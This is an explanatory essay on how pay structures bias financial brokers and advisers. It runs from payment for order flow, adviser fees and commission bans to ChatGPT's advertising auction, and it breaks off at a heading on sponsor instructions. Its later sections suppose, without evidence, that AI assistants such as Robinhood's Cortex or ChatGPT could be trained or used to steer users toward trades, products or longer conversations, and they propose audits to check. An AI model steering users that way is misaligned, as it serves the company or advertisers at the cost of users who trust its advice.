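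A broker that earns only cents per order has to encourage a very large number of orders. If a market maker pays a hypothetical fifth of a cent per share, an order for 100 shares earns the broker 20 cents, and the broker would need 250 such orders to earn the $50 that the old-fashioned broker took from one. Yet the twelve largest US brokerages together earned $3.8 billion from such payments in 2021, according to a congressional report cited in *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading* (Cielak, 2026, *New York University Law Review*).

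Payment for order flow can also give a broker a reason to send an order to the market maker that pays it more, even when another would give the customer a better price. In December 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, accused the trading app Robinhood of misleading customers about this source of income and of failing to get them the best terms.

Cielak describes how trading apps encourage customers to trade. Robinhood used to show confetti on the screen after a trade, and gave new customers a free share through an imitation scratch card. It dropped both under pressure from the Massachusetts regulator. The remaining prompts look more like information. By default, Robinhood alerts customers when a share on their watchlist moves about 5% in a day. Cielak gives "Margaret, grab the dip before it disappears!" as an invented example of a more personal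 alert.

Two of the studies that Cielak cites measured the effect of such alerts. In a doctoral dissertation, Austin Moss found that alerts about a 5% price move raised customers' trading by about 25% over the next fifteen minutes. Some of those customers may only have traded sooner than they would have anyway. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority avoided that problem by counting total trades in a controlled experiment with about 9,000 people. Notifications raised the number of trades by 11% and risky investments by 8%. The effects were larger for women, people aged 18 to 34 and those who knew less about finance.

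More trading can harm customers even when they pay no commission. Each trade still costs them the gap between the buying and selling prices, and a quick sale at a profit can bring a higher tax bill. Barber and Odean found in 2000, when brokers still charged commissions, that the customers who traded most earned the lowest returns. Abolishing the commission made each trade cheaper, but brokers still had the same reason to want more trades.

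### Rules for recommendations and for software

American brokers long had to recommend investments that were "suitable" for the customer, a standard that ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) calls a vague guideline. It gave customers little protection against being sold the worse of the two Microsoft bonds, for example. Both bonds carried exactly the same risk, so a customer for whom the better one was suitable could hardly call the worse one unsuitable.

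The SEC replaced this standard for ordinary customers with Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in 2020. When making a recommendation, a broker must now act in the customer's best interest, take reasonable care and disclose important conflicts. The broker must also have written policies for removing conflicts, or at least disclosing and reducing them. A broker today would struggle to justify recommending the 9% bond when the 11.25% bond was on the same list. The bonds Egan studied predate the regulation, so they can't show whether it has changed what brokers sell.

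Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations, and much of what a trading app does may not count as one. An alert that Nvidia has fallen 5% is not a recommendation, though it may well lead to a trade. Cielak points out that the regulation does not require a broker to explain why its software sent a customer a particular prompt.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have filled this gap. It covered conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and investment advisers use with customers, from simple predictive models to large language models. A firm would have had to work through several steps:

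1. Identify any conflict of interest in how it used the technology with customers.
2. Decide whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.
4. Keep testing the technology and keep records of what it found.

Under the SEC's rule, disclosure alone would not have been enough. Tierney (2023), in *The SEC's data analytics rule and the "Netflix problem" in securities regulation*, calls this change a "seismic shift" in the SEC's strategy. Tierney supported it because customers can't easily understand how such software works, and so can't protect themselves by reading about it. The Indian experiment gives another reason to doubt disclosure, since agents there moved to products whose commissions they didn't have to disclose.

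Brokers and fund companies objected that the SEC's definition of technology was so broad that it covered spreadsheets and routine emails. They also said that compliance costs would burden small firms most, and that Regulation Best Interest already protected customers. The objection about breadth was strong, but the SEC could have met it by narrowing the definition. The last objection fails for prompts that don't count as recommendations, because Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover them.

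Cielak also considers the proposal an overreach, and would instead make brokers show customers the main factors behind each prompt when it arrives. That is better timed than a warning in a document that few customers open. But suppose the app tells Margaret that it sent the alert because Nvidia fell and she often buys after a fall. She still doesn't know that the broker earns money if she trades. The disclosure would have to include the payment to be of much use.

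The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says the SEC does not intend to issue final rules and would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject, but gives no reason specific to this rule. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *One Fell Swoop*, connects the withdrawals to the Trump administration's wider deregulation and to SEC chair Paul Atkins's promise to return rulemaking to "regular order". When asked about the decision, the SEC said it was "getting back to [its] roots", according to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*. An insurance trade group that had complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" welcomed the decision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. None of these explanations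 contradicts the claim that software can favour the broker over the customer.

### Whether commissions suit small investors

Brokers have long replied to such criticism that commissions are the cheapest way for people with small savings to get help, particularly if they rarely trade. On cost alone, they can be right. An adviser who charges 1% a year would take $100 annually from the woman with $10,000, or about $1,000 over ten years, if the adviser accepted an account that small. A broker who charges a flat $50 per trade would cost her more than the adviser only if she traded more than twice a year.

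The comparison changes when the broker earns a percentage commission on a short-term product. The average fee on Egan's one-year bonds was 2.24%. A customer who put $10,000 into a new one each year would earn the broker about $224 a year, more than twice what the 1% adviser charges. The bank paid that fee, but out of money it could otherwise have paid the customer as interest.

Commission sellers also tend to give small investors the worst advice. The Indian agents gave poorer advice to customers who seemed to know less. Anagol and colleagues summarise a study of American funds by Bergstresser and colleagues, which found that funds sold through brokers did worse than funds sold in other ways, even before their higher fees were deducted. Brokers also did not stop their customers from chasing past returns, and preventing this is one of the more useful things an adviser can do for a beginner.

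A better defence of commissions is that they pay someone to approach people who would otherwise do nothing. Burton Hendrick wrote of American life insurance in 1906, "The company that employs no agents does no business." A family with an overpriced policy is better protected than a family with none, and the experiments in India did not measure that benefit. The defence is weaker for an app that sends alerts to people who already trade. Britain and Australia have decided that the harm outweighs the benefit and have restricted or banned commissions on much financial advice.

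### Brokers' AI assistants

Trading apps now offer AI assistants. In March 2025, Robinhood announced Cortex, which it designed to explain why a share price was moving and to turn a customer's opinion about a share into possible options trades. An option is a contract to buy or sell a share at a set price, and it often expires worthless. Robinhood offered Cortex to its Gold subscribers, who paid $5 a month.

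Customers therefore paid for Cortex directly through a subscription (F in the formula), which does not rise with trading volume. But more than half of Robinhood's revenue in 2024 came from customers' transactions (s × q), and its accounts show that options brought in about four times as much as shares. Robinhood thus has both of the commission broker's incentives, because it gains if the assistant leads customers to trade more and gains further if they move from shares to options.

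The strength of the incentive depends on the customer. At the invented rate of 20 cents an order, a customer would have to place 25 extra share orders a month to bring in as much as the $5 subscription. If a customer buys a fund twice a year, keeping the subscription matters more to the broker than any extra trade. A frequent options trader's extra trades could easily be worth more than the subscription.

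Robinhood would gain from such steering, but that doesn't show that Cortex does it. Greubel and colleagues have tested in a laboratory whether a chatbot can steer investors to a worse fund, but a broker's own assistant needs to be tested on real accounts, as FanDuel could have done with AceAI. A test of Cortex would compare how often customers trade, how much they put into options and what they earn after costs.

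Regulation Best Interest probably covers an assistant that suggests a particular options trade to a particular customer. It is less likely to cover one that explains why Nvidia's stock fell and shows a trade button below the explanation. The rule that the SEC withdrew would have applied to both.

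## Financial advisers paid by fee

A financial adviser who charges clients a fee and takes nothing from product sellers has no reason to prefer the worse of the two Microsoft bonds. In the formula, *s* is zero. But every way of setting a fee gives the adviser a reason to favour some kinds of advice or some ways of working.

Suppose a client has $300,000 in investments that return 6% a year before fees, and owes $100,000 on his mortgage. He asks an adviser whether to sell some investments to pay off the mortgage. The table shows what four advisers would earn from him in the first year, at invented rates.

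| Fee | He keeps the mortgage | He pays it off | How the adviser could earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly: $250 for each of four hours | $1,000 | $1,000 | Take longer |
| Flat: $1,500 for a written plan | $1,500 | $1,500 | Spend less time on each client |
| 1% of assets a year | $3,000 | $2,000 | Bring in more money |
| 10% of gains | $1,800 | $1,200 | Take bigger risks |

An adviser paid by the hour has no financial stake in what a client decides about a mortgage, but has a reason to work slowly. The client can't easily tell whether a question needed four hours or two. Hourly fees also discourage clients from asking for advice. A client who knows that a phone call will cost $125 may not call before making a foolish decision.

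An adviser who charges a flat fee is the clearest human example of an intermediary who is paid the same whatever the client's outcome. The fee gives the adviser a reason to spend less time on each client. An adviser who charges $1,500 for a plan earns $300 an hour if it takes five hours and $150 if it takes ten. The easiest hours to cut are the ones the client never sees, such as those spent comparing fund charges.

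An adviser who charges 1% of assets a year has a stake in the result, since the fee rises and falls in proportion to the portfolio, but the stake is small. If better advice raises a client's return on $300,000 from 6% to 7%, the client gains an extra $3,000 in a year and the adviser's annual fee rises by $30. If the adviser instead persuades the client to move another $100,000 into the account, the fee rises by $1,000. The adviser is therefore likely to earn much more from an hour spent attracting money than from an hour spent investing it well.

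### A percentage fee and the mortgage

If a client has $100,000 invested and owes the same amount on a mortgage at 6.5% interest, paying off the mortgage saves him $6,500 a year for certain. Keeping the money invested earns him $6,000 a year on average, or $5,000 after the adviser's $1,000 fee. Ignoring tax, he would be $1,500 a year better off paying off the mortgage, with less risk, but the adviser would lose the $1,000 annual fee.

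The fee can even change whether a client should pay off a mortgage. At a mortgage rate of 5.5%, someone who manages his own money gains an average of $500 a year by keeping the mortgage and staying invested, while a client who pays the 1% fee loses an average of $500. An honest adviser would have to explain that staying invested makes sense only if the client moves the money elsewhere.

The same bias affects any decision that takes money out of the account or keeps it from coming in, such as buying an annuity (an income for life), helping a daughter with the deposit on a house, or leaving an old pension where it is. In most of these cases an adviser can defend either answer. For example, money tied up in a house is hard to reach in an emergency, and shares may return more than 6%. So the client can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the fee influenced it.

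### A share of the gains

Giving the adviser a larger stake in the result rewards risk if that stake is a share of the gains alone, as in the earlier example of the $4,000 bet. Suppose a client can have either a sure gain of 100 or an even chance of winning or losing 300. The gamble is worth nothing on average, so almost anyone would choose the sure gain. An adviser who takes 10% of gains and bears no losses would earn 10 from the sure gain but an average of 15 from the gamble (half of 30).

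| Average result | Sure gain of 100 | Even chance of +300 or −300 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser takes 10% of gains only | 10 | 15 |
| Client of that adviser, after the fee | 90 | −15 |
| Adviser takes 10% of gains and bears 10% of losses | 10 | 0 |
| Client of that adviser, after the fee | 90 | 0 |

An adviser who shares only the client's gains recommends the gamble, which leaves the client 105 worse off on average than the sure gain would. If the adviser also bears 10% of the losses, they recommend the sure gain instead.

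Would a smaller share of the losses be enough? As before, *r* is the adviser's share of gains. Let *k* be the adviser's share of losses, *g* the sure gain, and *x* the amount the client could win or lose in the gamble. The gamble pays the adviser (*r* − *k*) × *x* / 2 on average and the sure gain pays *r* × *g*. The adviser prefers the gamble when

k < r × (1 − 2g / x)

With *r* at 10%, *g* at 100 and *x* at 300, the adviser prefers the gamble only if *k* is below 3.3%, a third of the adviser's share of gains. If the client could win or lose 3,000 instead, *k* has to be at least 9.3% to deter the adviser. The required share approaches 10% as the stakes grow, so only an equal share of losses protects the client against gambles of every size.

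Taking the same share of losses as of gains doesn't make an adviser as cautious as the client. An even chance of winning 400 or losing 200 is worth 100 on average, so an adviser with a 10% share earns an average of 10, the same as from a sure gain of 100. A client who needs the money for a deposit next spring would much prefer the sure gain, while an adviser with 200 clients can expect the wins and losses to even out. The adviser also has to be able to pay, and one who owes 10% of a very large loss may go out of business instead.

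### The American rule on performance fees

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally bans advisers from charging ordinary investors a share of their gains, because Congress thought that an adviser with much to gain and little to lose would speculate with clients' money. The fourth adviser in the mortgage table would be breaking the law in the United States.

Registered funds, such as mutual funds, originally fell outside the ban. Many paid their managers a bonus for good performance with no comparable penalty for bad performance. In 1970 Congress extended the ban to funds but allowed a *fulcrum fee*, which must fall after poor results as well as rise after good ones. According to the SEC's *Performance-Based Investment Advisory Fees* (2026), the fund and its manager choose a suitable index of share or bond prices and a period over which to average the results, and the fee rises or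 falls in proportion to how far the fund beats or trails the index.

Suppose a fund with $1 billion pays its manager a basic fee of 0.60%, or $6 million a year, and adds or subtracts 0.02 percentage points for each point by which the fund beats or trails the index. The manager earns $7 million if the fund beats the index by five points and $5 million if it trails by five. A bet with an even chance of either result therefore earns the manager $6 million on average, the same as making no bet.

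Comparing the fund with an index also means that the manager earns nothing extra merely because the market went up. When the market falls, the result can look odd to investors, because shareholders pay a higher rate if their fund loses 20% in a year when its index loses 25%.

Fulcrum fees are the only performance fees open to most registered funds, but few retail funds use them. The overwhelming majority charge a flat percentage of assets instead, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019). Managers have reason to prefer a flat percentage, since it lets them earn more by attracting money without risking a penalty for poor performance.

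The SEC also lets advisers charge wealthy clients a share of gains without taking a matching share of losses. The client must have at least $1.4 million under the adviser's management or a net worth above $2.7 million, excluding their home. These thresholds took effect on June 29, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Raises Threshold for ‘Qualified Client’ Status, Effective June 29, 2026* (2026). When the SEC created the exemption in 1985, it reasoned that such clients would be financially experienced and able to bear the risk. Wealth does help a client absorb losses, but it doesn't reduce the adviser's incentive to recommend risky investments.

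### What fiduciary duty adds

American investment advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the courts have read into the 1940 Act. It has two parts. The duty of care requires the adviser to learn enough about the client and the investments to give suitable advice. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser not to put his own interests first, and to disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to consent to them. An adviser on a percentage fee who answers the mortgage question should therefore explain that repayment would reduce the fee, and recommend repayment anyway if it is better for the client. The duty still applies when an adviser charges a performance fee. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade group, told the SEC that any such fee would still have to be consistent with the adviser's fiduciary duties, and that the adviser would have to disclose it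 fully (ICI 1998).

A client who wants compensation usually relies on state law. He has to prove that the adviser owed him a duty and breached it, that the breach caused him a loss, and how large the loss was. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client can use the federal Investment Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful contract and recover the fees, but not to recover investment losses. The SEC can act against a disloyal adviser without showing that any client lost money.

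Fiduciary duty rewards care more directly than a performance fee does. A performance fee depends on how the fund does, so a careful adviser can earn less than a careless one who gets lucky. In a fiduciary case, the court looks at what the adviser did at the time, including what he asked the client and what he disclosed, so a careful adviser is not liable even if the investment does badly. However, a careless adviser whose investment does well usually avoids liability too, because the client has no loss to claim for.

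The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter everyday bad advice, though. Suppose an adviser persuades a client to put off repaying his 6.5% mortgage for three years. The client loses $4,500 and the adviser collects an extra $3,000 in fees. If there is a 2% chance that the client notices, sues and wins his money back, the adviser's expected liability, L, is $90. Few lawyers would take the case, and the client would have trouble proving that the advice was wrong and not merely debatable. Fiduciary duty protects better against large or flagrant breaches. It also helps because some advisers take it seriously whether or not anyone would catch them.

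### After the commission bans

Britain banned product sellers from paying commission to advisers on new retail investments at the end of 2012, under a reform called the Retail Distribution Review. The Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages, pensions and life insurance in January 2013 and extended the ban to investment firms a year later. Australia's ban became compulsory in July 2013 but exempted most life insurance, and existing commissions could continue until 2021.

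The effect on product choice is clearest in Britain. The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the reform in 2014 for the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions and towards those that had paid little or none, such as index funds, as one would expect if commissions had been influencing what customers bought.

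The effect on price is harder to judge, because clients used to pay for advice through the price of the product. In Britain, most advisers replaced commission with a percentage of the client's money. An FCA review in 2020 found that they charged on average about 2.4% for initial advice and 0.8% a year afterwards, or £240 and then £80 a year on £10,000. The ban removed the incentive to sell one fund instead of another, but many clients now have an adviser who earns less if the client uses invested money to pay off a mortgage. Dutch mortgage advisers more often charge a flat fee, commonly a few thousand euros, which doesn't grow with the size of the loan.

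In Australia, the research firm Adviser Ratings found that the median fee for ongoing advice rose from about A$2,500 a year in 2018 to about A$3,500 in 2021. The number of advisers fell from roughly 28,000 at the end of 2018 to fewer than 16,000 in 2023. Most of those who left did so at least five years after the country's ban on commissions began. By then, a public inquiry into misconduct had driven the big banks out of the business, and the government had introduced an exam and a degree requirement. Opponents of commission bans often cite these figures, but the ban doesn't explain their timing very well.

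The longest argument has been about people in Britain who get no advice. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) reports that only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments, pensions or retirement planning in the year to May 2024. The regulator estimates that the market for advice and guidance underserves about 23 million people. Critics of the ban say it created this *advice gap* by making people with small savings pay a visible fee, which many refuse to do. They are probably right that some people stopped getting advice, since an adviser who needs £500 to cover the cost of a case can't serve someone with £5,000 at a price that person would accept.

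But many of the 23 million never had advice, and some of those who did were getting a sales pitch, so the figure does not show how many people lost advice because of the ban. The share of adults taking advice has risen from 6% since the FCA's regular survey began in 2017, but the survey started too late for a comparison with the years of commission. The FCA also notes that British households keep only 19% of their financial assets in retail investments, compared with 38% in the EU and 56% in the United States. That gap also reflects different pension systems and old habits of saving in cash, so it cannot safely be blamed on the ban.

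### Britain's targeted support

The FCA has created a cheaper kind of help, called *targeted support*, rather than bring back commissions. A firm sorts customers into groups with similar needs and gives everyone in a group the same suggestion, without studying each person's finances in depth. It might suggest that customers with more than £10,000 in cash and no plans to spend it consider a particular investment fund. The board made the rules final in February 2026, according to the FCA's *PS25/22* page, and they took effect on April 6. The FCA estimates that firms could offer this support to at least 18 million people within a decade.

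The rules on pay are a compromise. Firms can't accept commissions from third parties, except for referring customers to brokers that search the whole annuity market. But they can offer the service free and fund it from other parts of their corporate group. Almost all who commented agreed that few customers would use the service if they had to pay for it. Nearly a fifth of respondents objected that this arrangement favours large companies that sell their own products, and seven said it could undermine the principles behind the commission ban.

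A company that gives financial advice for a fee and also sells its own funds can have the same reason to steer customers as a commission broker, even though no commission changes hands. Suppose its fund charges 0.75% a year and a competitor's similar fund charges 0.15%. On £10,000, the company collects £75 a year if the customer buys its fund and nothing if the customer buys the competitor's. The FCA requires any payment between the company's advice and fund businesses to reflect roughly what the service costs, but the company as a whole still keeps the £75.

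The FCA relies on other rules to control this. Suggestions must be suitable for the group, products must offer fair value, and firms must tell customers if a product costs a different amount when bought through targeted support. The FCA also planned to make firms disclose how they funded the service, but dropped the requirement after a third of respondents complained, mostly that the arrangements would be hard to explain. A customer may therefore get free help without learning that the firm's parent company profits from the suggestion.

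Few firms have joined so far. Thirteen had applied by the summer, up from seven in March, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026). Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026) reports that the money app Plum, which received permission in October, plans to deliver its suggestions through AI. The scheme suits software because once a firm has designed the groups, sorting millions of people into them takes little extra work. The FCA plans to review take-up within two years of opening applications, and may later look at whether customers are better off.

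In December 2026 the FCA went further and published rules for *limited-scope advice*, which will start on June 2, 2027. Advisers will then be able to make a recommendation for one specific need without assessing the client's entire finances, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). The advice must still be suitable and in the customer's interests. The FCA says hundreds of thousands of people could get more help (*Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions*, 2026).

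Advisers expected less when the FCA proposed the changes. Panayi's *Proposed simplified advice rules unlikely to help service new clients, advisers say* reports that 57% of the 282 advisers surveyed by the investment platform AJ Bell thought the proposals were unlikely to help them serve new clients. The consumer group Which? supported cheaper and narrower advice in its response to *The FCA’s consultation on Simplifying the Pensions & Investment Advice Rules*, but warned that simplification must not weaken consumer protection. That worry is reasonable. If the man with the mortgage asks only how to invest $100,000, an adviser who limits the advice to that question could recommend a good fund and never discover that he should have repaid his loan. An adviser on a percentage fee would also have no financial reason to ask about the loan.

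### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

All these reforms assume that advisers know what is good for their clients and that the way they are paid keeps them from recommending it. One way to test this is to look at how advisers invest their own savings. An adviser keeps all the gains on his own money and bears all the losses, so *r* is 1, which ties him to the result more closely than any fee could.

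Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared how Canadian advisers and their clients invested. A 2017 draft covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor’s Personal Investing Performance?*. The advisers typically invested the way they told their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently risen, preferred expensive managed funds and diversified too little. After costs, both groups earned about 3% a year less than a fair benchmark. In the 2017 draft, the advisers did slightly worse than their clients even before costs.

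Most of the advisers evidently believed in these funds. They kept investing in the same way after they had left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade by saying that they owned the funds themselves.

Commissions may still be harmful. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the work, also found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. Commissions may also partly explain advisers' beliefs. A firm that depends on commissions will probably prefer to hire people who think expensive funds are worth the money, and its training is unlikely to change their minds. If so, banning commissions could slowly improve advice as firms hire and train different people. It would do little for the clients of an adviser who already believes in the wrong funds, because he would recommend the same funds even if he were paid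 to do his best for them.

### Investors who ignore good advice

In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues studied what happens when the advice is good and the adviser has no conflict of interest. Working with one of Germany's largest brokerages, they offered such investment advice to about 8,000 active customers, chosen at random from several hundred thousand. Only about 5% accepted. Those who did hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios improved little.

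*Good Financial Advice*, the researchers' summary, reports that the advice would have helped people if they had followed it. The advice was free, so price can't explain why so few people accepted it. Those who did were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and more experienced, while those who most needed help were the least likely to take it. This suggests that cheap, honest advice may not close Britain's advice gap by itself.

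Suppose following the advice would have been worth €100 a year to each customer. All 8,000 customers together could have gained €800,000 a year. The roughly 400 who accepted the offer of advice could have gained at most €40,000, and would have gained far less because they mostly ignored the advice. Improving the adviser's incentives would have left nearly all of the missed gain unrecovered.

The German customers were already trading through a brokerage and hadn't asked for help, so other people might respond better, such as those who ask a chatbot where to put their savings. But they may still ignore the answer if it is to sell a fund they like.

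## Advertising in ChatGPT

Most people who ask ChatGPT for advice pay nothing for it. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, it had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and a reported 35 million of them, about 4%, subscribed to the Plus or Pro plan. Since February 2026, advertisers have paid part of the cost of serving the rest.

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). In December 2025 OpenAI postponed its advertising plans to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land. On January 16, 2026, it published five principles for advertising, and on February 9 it began showing advertisements to American adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no advertisements.

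In March, OpenAI said it was earning money from advertisements at an annual rate of $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. By August 31, the rate had reached $1 billion. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. That month, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 83, though another report says 89. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI had signed deals with two advertising technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused ad space.

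Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is less than $1 for each of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. OpenAI therefore has little to gain today from changing an answer to please an advertiser. But Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives OpenAI's ad revenue goals as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. With the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in October, $100 billion would be about $83 per user, and the temptation to favor advertisers would be much larger.

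### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT why his bedroom wall is damp. OpenAI explained in October 2026 how it picks the advertisement that might appear below the answer, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses them to find advertisements that might match.
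2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other checks cover each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and the likely response to it. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates.
4. An auction, not the language model, decides the placement and the price.
5. A last check drops any advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below the answer.

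These services run separately from the system that writes the answer, so the man gets his answer even if the advertising side breaks down.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It doesn't give a formula, but the usual version works like this:

Score = bid × relevance

Price = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a waterproofing company makes $2,000 profit on each job, while a handyman who clears blocked gutters makes $50. If one click in 50 leads to a job, a click is worth $40 to the company and $1 to the handyman. OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. The company can bid $5, but the handyman would lose money on any bid above $1. If both are equally relevant, the company wins and pays $1. The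 handyman wins only if OpenAI's system rates him more than five times as relevant.

An auction like this favours whoever earns the most from a customer. In some markets that may be the better seller. A good restaurant can afford to bid more than a bad one because its customers come back. But damp treatment is a credence good. If the company treats the wall and also clears the gutter, the wall dries out, and the man never learns that he needed only the $50 gutter clearing.

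### What advertisers pay for

OpenAI first charged advertisers for views. In May 2026 it added payment per click and tools that track what people do after they click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Advertisers can now also have the system look for people who are likely to buy. If such a campaign is billed by click, the advertiser still pays for each click, whether or not the person buys. OpenAI's help page mentions other billing options, and according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*, OpenAI has promised to let advertisers bid on a pay-per-purchase basis.

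The table shows what OpenAI would earn from the man with the damp wall, at invented prices of 5 cents per view, $1 per click and $50 per purchase.

| Advertiser pays for | He ignores the advertisement | He clicks but doesn't buy | He buys treatment he needs | He buys treatment he doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A view | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| A click | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| A purchase | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |

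The last two columns are identical. Payment per click gives OpenAI an incentive to get him to click, and payment per purchase would give it the incentives of a commission broker, but neither gives it a reason to care whether he needed the treatment.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now use payment per click or "outcome-optimized" bidding. "Outcome" here means the advertiser's outcome. In OpenAI's example of a good one, an online shop's advertisements brought in three times what they cost. The tracking tools can record that a user bought a product, but OpenAI would need to ask someone other than the seller whether it was worth buying.

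### What answer independence covers

*Answer independence* is the principle meant to protect users. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Answers are supposed to depend on what is most helpful to the user, and OpenAI promises to label ads and keep them separate from the answers.

This rules out the worst things an advertiser might want to buy. The waterproofing company can't pay to appear in the answer or to have ChatGPT leave out the gutter. Running the advertising system separately also makes accidental influence less likely. OpenAI also says it keeps advertisements away from sensitive or regulated topics, and it lists health, mental health and politics as examples, but not personal finance.

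The promise is less clear about how OpenAI trains the model. The company decides what counts as helpful and how to measure it. ChatGPT shows an advertisement only when a relevant one exists, so a conversation about things to buy is worth more to OpenAI than one about poetry. A model that suggested products slightly more often would create more places for advertisements, even if no advertiser influenced any answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way. But if it did, the extra suggestions would be hard to distinguish from an honest attempt to help, because people with damp walls often want to know what to buy.

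Advertising could also reward longer conversations. OpenAI says it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", which rules out the most obvious way to increase advertising income. But it sells space below answers, so it could still gain from giving more of them. If ChatGPT explains the damp in one reply, there is one place for an advertisement, but there are four if it first asks about the gutters, then the outside wall and then the heating. Those questions might also lead to much better advice, so a user can't tell whether their purpose is to help or to create more advertising space.

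OpenAI could also expand advertising without breaking its promise. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, compared ChatGPT's plain first advertisements to Google's from 25 years earlier. He pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to reach users, which he saw as a large loophole. OpenAI has since tested placements shared by several advertisers and introduced a more visual format. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as letting people who click an advertisement start a conversation with the business's own AI agent. The promise of answer independence, which covers what ChatGPT tells the man about his wall, doesn't obviously extend to what the waterproofing company's agent tells him next in the same app.

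### Checking the promise

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that early advertisements had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. This is good evidence that the advertisements didn't annoy people, but not that ChatGPT's answers stayed the same.

No one outside OpenAI appears to have published an audit of whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers. Independent researchers have begun to study the advertisements, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. Part of an audit of the answers would be fairly easy, because users on the Free plan can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day. A researcher could put the same 1,000 questions to free accounts with and without advertisements, and ask experts to compare the answers without knowing which accounts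 they came from.

If ChatGPT mentioned more products to accounts with advertisements than to accounts without them, OpenAI would need to explain why. Finding no difference would be some evidence that advertising doesn't affect ChatGPT while it writes an answer. It wouldn't show whether advertising had influenced training, since both groups would presumably be using the same model. To find that out, an auditor would need OpenAI's internal records, especially any showing whether the company looked at advertising income when it chose between versions of the model.

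### Free access and companies that refuse advertisements

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that the income lets it offer free and cheap plans with higher limits and better models. ChatGPT is expensive to run. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing power at more than $9 billion. People who can't afford $20 a month for a subscription often can't afford a professional either, so a worse free version would hurt them most.

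This is a serious argument, but advertising does not yet keep ChatGPT free. OpenAI offered a free version for more than three years without advertisements, and $1 billion is a twentieth of the company's 2025 revenue. The argument will strengthen if advertising income grows as planned, but so will the incentive to favour advertisers. That incentive mainly affects users who can't pay to avoid advertisements.

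OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be careful, because many users would leave if they felt that ChatGPT was selling to them. According to Digiday, OpenAI's executives keep telling advertisers that the user's experience comes before advertisers' returns. But the risk of losing users deters OpenAI only from changes that users would notice, such as intrusive advertisements, and not from slightly changing the answers.

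Anthropic paid for a Super Bowl advertisement criticising advertisements in AI chatbots. The AI search company Perplexity "walked away entirely" from advertising, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), while Google and Microsoft both show advertisements in their AI products. A company that sells mostly to businesses gives up much less revenue by refusing advertisements than one with a billion users who mostly pay nothing.

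Refusing advertisements removes a company's need to please advertisers, but it doesn't give the company a stake in the user's result. Anthropic earns the same whether Claude tells the man to buy waterproofing he doesn't need or to clear the gutter.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

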